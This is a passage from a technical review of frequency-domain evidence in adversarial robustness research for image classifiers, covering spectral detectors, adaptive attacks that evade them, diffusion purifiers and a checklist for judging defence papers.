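*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers* shows that a detector can fail when an attack changes the spectrum in the opposite direction from the attacks it was trained on. The attack is hidden in the weights of a super-resolution network, which produces a convincing enlargement that the classifier mislabels. The detector averages the power spectrum within each of 256 rings and passes the results to a set of decision trees. The researchers trained it on two super-resolution networks at a time and tested it on a third. Its accuracy was 97% on EDSR, 86% on SwinIR and 50% on SRCNN, where it classified every attacked image as clean. The attack had raised the power at the highest frequencies in EDSR and SwinIR but lowered it at most of those frequencies in SRCNN. After training on all three networks, the detector reached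 86% on SRCNN.

Ordinary processing changes spectra too. Sharpening that raises the amplitude at 16 cycles by 3% increases the power there by 6%, as much as the flat perturbation of 8/255 does in the model image. Resizing can weaken fine detail or add false waves. JPEG compression deletes small high-frequency coefficients, which could remove an attack's marks from the spectrum while leaving its coarser part effective. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes how the transposed convolutions in image generators break the usual $1/f$ decline, without any attack. Training a detector only on untouched photographs and attacked copies does not teach it to tell these causes apart.

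### A detector for brain scans

A detector trained only on clean images does not learn the marks of particular attacks. In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging* (2024), Najafi, Morsali and colleagues used this approach on scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the Fourier transforms of clean scans. An attacked scan should be harder to reconstruct, so the detector rejects scans with a large reconstruction error.

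The dataset contained 86,437 images in four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Of the test images, 37% were clean and the rest came from seven attacks, including four that work on wavelet or cosine frequencies. A ResNet-50 classifier was about 91% accurate with the detector and 47% to 52% accurate under attack without it.

These figures seem to measure the accuracy of the diagnosis, not of the detection. With the detector, the smallest of the four classifiers reaches at best 97.95%, exactly its accuracy on clean scans. At 4/255, less effective versions of the detector often give results close to those with no detector. If the accuracy covers only scans that the detector let through, a detector that rejected most clean scans could score just as well. Najafi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so a hospital could not tell how many patients' scans the system would wrongly reject.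 They also write that they trained the autoencoder on the entire dataset. If that included the clean test scans, false alarms would be rarer in the test than on new patients.

### Attackers who account for the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The methods included second classifiers, statistical tests, blurring, and principal component analysis, but none used a Fourier spectrum. Principal component analysis splits images into patterns ordered by how much they vary across a dataset. Six detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector.

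One of the ten, by Gong and colleagues, was a neural network trained to separate clean from attacked images. It detected 98% of C&W attacks on the MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of them meant flagging 40% of clean images. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra class for "attacked". If $Z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$ and $D$ is the detector's score, positive for attacked images, the new scores are

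$$G_i=Z_i\ \ (i\le N),\qquad G_{N+1}=(D+1)\max_j Z_j$$

As long as the largest $Z_j$ is positive, $G$ chooses the extra class exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ choose a wrong class among the first $N$ therefore fools both networks. This attack always succeeded on MNIST, with average perturbations only about 10% larger than before, and on CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%.

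A study of principal components is also a warning for spectral detectors. On MNIST, attacked images had unusually large values in the least important components. These components mostly described border pixels, which are almost always black in the original digits. The difference came from the dataset, and it disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The most resistant detector measured how much the classifier's predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It still detected 60% of the images from a first adaptive attack. After Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, 98% of attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be about five times as large, but they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how their detectors perform under such attacks, including the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

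Harder and colleagues left adaptive attacks as an open question, but much of the answer for their image-amplitude detector follows from its formula. An attacker who changes only the phases leaves every $|\hat x_c[k,l]|$ unchanged, so $s(x)$ stays the same, apart from small effects of clipping and rounding. If the phases of the gradient and the image are unrelated, phase changes can use half of the gradient's energy. To first order, an L2 attack restricted to phase changes then keeps $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 71%, of its effect, and a perturbation about 1.4 times as large makes up the difference. Amerehi and Healy's phase attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers suggest that such attacks work in practice. A phase-only attack would still change the feature maps that other detectors use, so an attacker would have to include those detectors in the objective.

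Later work fits the pattern that Carlini and Wagner found. Feature squeezing simplifies an image and checks whether the prediction changes. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a stronger attack broke this defence in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences in 2020 and stressed that no single attack strategy would have been enough for all of them.

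Some recent papers test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) looks for image regions with large wavelet coefficients. One of its three adaptive attacks limits the contrast of the adversarial pattern to keep those coefficients small. The paper reports the defence's results under the strongest of the three. In the related task of deepfake video detection, *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) optimises changes to the amplitude spectrum against each detector. Detectors without special training fell to an average AUC of 47% to 56%. The paper's own detector fell from 93% on clean videos to 66%.

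Nie and colleagues use a detector to decide which images their defence for CLIP should repair. It compares CLIP's features for an image with those for a blurred copy, and flags the image if the two differ too much. Both the blur and CLIP have usable gradients, so an attacker could also optimise the perturbation to keep the two sets of features similar. A low-frequency attack might evade the detector even without this step, because the blur would leave most of the perturbation in place.

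### Does a clean verdict mean the attack is gone?

Mustafa and colleagues used a detector to check whether super-resolution had repaired attacked images. They retrained the last part of an Inception v3 network on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images, and it separated the two with 99.6% accuracy. It then classified around 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. They took this to confirm that restoration returns most attacked images to the set of natural images.

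The result shows only that the detector accepts these images. As the paper describes it, the detector's training included no super-resolved images, and super-resolution changes the fine detail that a detector may rely on. Plain enlargement might have had a similar effect, but the paper does not report that comparison.

A restored image can also pass the detector as clean and still be misclassified. Under MDI²FGSM, the strongest attack tested, the three classifiers labelled only 32% to 36% of the restored images correctly. If the detector also accepted 91% of those images, more than half would have been both accepted as clean and misclassified.

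## What spectral evidence shows about robustness

Papers on frequency and adversarial attacks make claims of very different strength. The table lists four, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What spectra contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The attack put its energy in this band | Spectra of many perturbations, with a stated measure | All the evidence needed |
| The classifier is sensitive in this band | Errors caused by perturbations within the band | Support, from gradient spectra and Fourier heat maps |
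| Restoration removed the perturbation | The surviving perturbation and its effect on the classifier | The energy that survived in each band |
| The defended classifier is robust | Accuracy under adaptive attacks on the whole system | Ideas for attacks, but no proof |

Robustness concerns every perturbation within the limit, including those that nobody has computed yet, but a spectrum describes only the perturbations that someone has measured. Suppose a perturbation is mostly high-frequency, and a restored image contains less high-frequency energy than the attacked one. Concluding from this that the defence works, without further evidence, is a common mistake.

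### Perturbations with the same power spectrum

A power spectrum also leaves out the phases, which determine whether the waves in a perturbation line up with the gradient and raise the loss. To test how much this matters, a control would keep the amplitude of every wave in a successful perturbation, randomize the phases, and add the result to the same clean image. Mirrored frequencies need opposite phases so that the pixel values stay real. The scrambled perturbation has the same energy in each coefficient as the original, and therefore the same total energy and the same ratio to the image.

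If the original perturbation is perfectly aligned with the gradient, it raises the loss by $\sum|\hat g|\,|\hat\delta|$, where the sum covers all frequencies and colour channels. After scrambling, the average change is zero, and its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\sum|\hat g|^2\,|\hat\delta|^2}$$

With flat spectra on a CIFAR-10 image, this is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of the original effect. It rises to 12% if all the energy is spread evenly over the 25 lowest frequencies in each channel, so the control works best for perturbations with broad spectra.

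These figures are predictions from a linear model, because a published result for exactly this test is hard to find. If every change in the original perturbation is exactly plus or minus 8/255, scrambling preserves the total energy but spreads the values into a bell curve, and about a third of them exceed the 8/255 limit. Clipping those values would alter the spectrum, so starting from an L2 attack is simpler. A graded version of the test could shift each phase by a random angle of up to $\Delta$ in either direction. This multiplies the average first-order effect by $\sin\Delta/\Delta$, which is 90% at 45°, 64% at 90° and zero at 180°.

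The closest published control comes from a study of human vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) flipped each perturbation vertically before adding it to the image, to rule out the possibility that the perturbations only made the images harder to see. The flip swaps the energy of left-leaning and right-leaning diagonal stripes. It leaves the rest of the power spectrum and the average over each ring unchanged, and keeps every pixel change within the limit.

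Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations of 32/255 against ten ImageNet classifiers at once, for example to make them label a cat as a dog. They then tested two other classifiers on images with either the original perturbations or flipped copies of them. Accuracy was 6% to 17% with the original perturbations and 85% to 95% with the flipped ones. On the ten classifiers used to compute the perturbations, accuracy was 0% with the originals and 73% to 97% with the flipped ones. Flipping removed most of the perturbations' effect even though it preserves their internal shapes, such as edges, which phase scrambling would destroy.

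Random noise is a looser control because its flat spectrum may not match the attack's. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), randomly changing each pixel value by ±0.02 had little effect on classifiers that were 81.8% accurate on clean images. BIM perturbations reduced their accuracy to 63.3% in one setting and 13.2% in another.

An experiment on diffusion purifiers provides a similar, though unintended, control. Liu and Wei attacked a purified CIFAR-10 classifier while holding the purifier's random noise fixed. Robust accuracy was 23.7% when they tested the images with the same noise and 77.4% with a different draw. Perturbations computed for two draws had an average correlation of 0.08. They came from the same attack, purifier and classifier, so there is little reason to expect their average power spectra to differ. If two perturbations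 have identical amplitudes at every frequency, their correlation is the energy-weighted average of the cosine of their phase differences. A value of 0.08 would then mean that the phases were almost unrelated.

In another test, on an undefended classifier, Liu and Wei gradually turned random perturbations towards the attack direction while keeping the L2 norm constant. On a typical image, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% over about a tenth of the range between the two directions. The graded phase test might therefore also show a sudden drop, although the first-order effect changes smoothly.

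*Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) separated the phases and amplitudes of attacked images. Images with only the attacked phases fooled classifiers more often than images with only the attacked amplitudes, though neither kind was as effective as the full attack. In a linear model, the two would have equal effects if the phases of the gradient and the image were unrelated, so the classifiers seem to have been more sensitive to the phase changes.

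*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) found a stronger imbalance between phase and magnitude inside classifiers. Randomising the phases of their internal representations reduced accuracy to about 2%, while replacing each image's magnitudes with the average over a batch of images kept accuracy near the clean level of 78%. These tests used clean images, so they make it more plausible that phase matters in attacks but don't measure how much.

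### Training classifiers to match a spectrum

If an image change's power spectrum explained why it is harmful, training on noise with the same spectrum should make a model more robust to that change. Yin and colleagues tested this with fog noise, which copies the amplitudes of simulated fog but not its phases. The table gives accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images.

| Severity of fog | Standard training | Training with fog noise |
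|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Training with fog noise more than doubled the error rate at every severity.

The random phases are one likely reason, and Yin and colleagues suggest another. Natural images are concentrated in low frequencies, so a classifier can more easily learn to ignore fine variation than coarse variation. Training one classifier on real fog and another on the same fog with scrambled phases could separate the two explanations. If random phases are the problem, only the second classifier should do badly on foggy images.

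A broader mixture of training images worked better than matching the spectrum. AutoAugment, which wasn't designed to resemble fog, averaged 94.6% on foggy images across the five severities, compared with 90.0% for standard training. Fog isn't an adversarial attack, so these figures don't directly measure robust accuracy, but they show that robustness to one set of changes doesn't always carry over to another with the same power spectrum.

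A close correlation between spectra and adversarial robustness can also be misleading. Shao and colleagues compared eleven classifiers, seven trained to imitate activity in different regions of the human visual cortex and four controls. Perturbations against the more robust classifiers had a larger share of their power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for the share below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the share in the top octave. The shares add up to 100%, so an increase in one band means a decrease elsewhere, and the correlations are not independent.

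Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies caused the robustness by training new classifiers with 30% or 50% of the training images altered. They scrambled the phases of those images outside a chosen frequency band, which made that band the most useful one to learn from. The perturbation spectra shifted towards the band as intended.

But steering the classifiers towards 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust, and stronger steering made them worse. Steering towards low frequencies gave modest gains at best, although it shifted the spectra much further than imitating the visual cortex had. The spectrum was a good indicator of robustness among the original eleven classifiers, but changing it did little to make new ones robust.

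### What purifiers do to a perturbation

A purifier can undo a perturbation or replace it with a different change, and the spectrum of the restored image does not show which happened. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined this pixel by pixel in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using eight purifiers: a mean filter, a Gaussian blur with a little added noise, JPEG compression at quality 20, and five diffusion methods, including DiffPure.

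They purified a clean ImageNet photograph and five copies of it, each with different random noise of ±16/255 added. For purifiers with internal randomness, they averaged ten runs on each image. They then compared the five purified copies with the purified clean photograph and sorted every pixel value into one of three groups.

- A value was "purified" if none of the five copies differed by more than 2/255.
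- It was "smooth" if all five differed by more than 2/255 in the same direction, although the noise had pushed the value both up and down.
- All other values were "sensitive", because the output still depended on the noise or was unstable.

The maps had many smooth values and fewer purified ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it. This conclusion is a qualitative reading of the maps, not a measured share of the perturbation.

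Some of the smooth values in the diffusion maps may be due to chance. All five comparisons use the same purified clean photograph, so a random error in that photograph shifts every difference in the same direction. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 tests, the purifier's randomness typically changed each value by about 15/255. Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 5/255, which is still above the threshold. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, about one value in six would count as smooth even if the input noise had no effect on the purifier's output. The ImageNet purifiers may be less random, and the mean filter and JPEG have no randomness.

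Wang and colleagues also ran the purifiers on a clean photograph. The filters and JPEG returned nearly the same image, while the diffusion models made larger, structured changes. The simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, should therefore mislead an evaluation less often for filters than for diffusion models.

To measure robustness, the paper placed each purifier in front of a ResNet-50 and tested attacks with a limit of 4/255 on 500 images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. PGDTransfer, the paper's own attack, follows the gradient through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps.

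| Purifier | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

DiffPure resisted 84% of the attacks made with BPDA but only 36% of those made with PGDTransfer, so an evaluation that relied on BPDA would have overstated its robustness. The difference was much smaller for the two filters. SSNI is an exception among the diffusion methods because BPDA already succeeded against it 64% of the time.

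The results fit the explanation that BPDA fails when a purifier is far from the identity, but they don't test it directly. Wang and colleagues computed both adaptive attacks on the three-step purifier and then applied the same images to all eight targets, so BPDA approximated the same purifier as the identity in every row of the table. Differences between the rows also reflect how well the perturbations transferred. A direct test would require running BPDA separately on each target.

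The PGDTransfer column probably still underestimates what a full adaptive attack could do, because the attacker never used the target purifier. When Wang and colleagues computed the gradient through the mean filter itself, the attack succeeded every time. The same experiment shows why a purifier's response to random noise does not prove that it removes attacks. Perturbations optimised to survive a mean filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, while those optimised through the three-step diffusion model fooled it 63.6% of the time.

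Distortion from the restoration itself may account for some of the failures. Wang and colleagues say that they used only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack, but they also report 87% clean accuracy for the mean filter. If both statements refer to the same images, up to 13 percentage points of that filter's failures would have occurred without an attack.

### Where spectra are useful

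Spectral evidence is often more useful for explaining why a defence fails than for showing that it works. In 2019, Yin and colleagues used their heat maps to argue that JPEG, or any other method that mainly removes high frequencies, should not withstand worst-case attacks. Such methods preserve lower frequencies, where the standard classifier also made errors. The low-frequency attacks on defended classifiers by Sharma and colleagues support this argument. An attacker needs only one weak band, so finding one is much stronger evidence against robustness than failing to find one is for it.

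Frequency can also predict the side effects of a defence. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a low-pass filter at its input that kept only the central 15 × 15 square of frequencies. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose from 73% to 89% on images with Gaussian blur, which mostly affects fine detail, but fell from 90% to 82% on foggy images, where the change is mostly coarse.

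Spectra also help evaluators choose stress tests. A plot of the frequencies that pass through a purifier suggests which bands to attack. For example, an attack could be confined to the low frequencies, which Pei and colleagues copy in FreqPure.

When two restoration methods have the same robust accuracy, spectra could show whether they fail for the same reason. In tests by Räber and colleagues, the high-realism versions of the compression models MRIC and CRDR both left the ResNet-50 with about 21% accuracy at 8/255. One model might let through coarse perturbations and the other fine ones. The spectra of the perturbations that survive each model under its strongest attack would show whether this happens.

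Within one family of purifiers, the size of the perturbation left after purification can predict robust accuracy. The table gives Liu and Wei's figures for the fraction of a random perturbation's L2 norm that survived.

| Sampler | Noise steps | Surviving fraction | Robust accuracy with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
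| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

The two samplers follow nearly the same curve, so this measurement is a way to compare similar purifiers with little compute before running compute-intensive attacks. It cannot replace the attacks, because a purifier that returned the same grey image for every input would have a surviving fraction of zero but leave the classifier nothing to recognise.

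### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Does the spectrum average over many images? The paper should also say whether it includes unsuccessful attacks.

2. Does the paper state its yardstick: total energy, energy per coefficient or damage relative to the image? It should also give any cut-off between low and high frequencies in cycles per image, together with the image size.

3. Does it report the surviving perturbation separately from restoration distortion, with any random noise held fixed? Accuracy on restored clean images should appear beside robust accuracy.

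4. If the defence changes the image's size, is there a plain-resizing control? It should produce the same final size as the defence and face the same attacks.

5. Are there band-limited attacks on the defended system? The attacker should optimise the perturbation within each band, not filter a finished one. At least one attack should use the frequencies that the restoration step is meant to preserve.

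6. Is there an adaptive attack on the full system? It should use gradients through every step where possible and average over enough random draws. The paper should show that more steps or more draws hardly change the result. DiffPure's falling estimates are one warning, and Athalye and colleagues provide another. They examined a defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.
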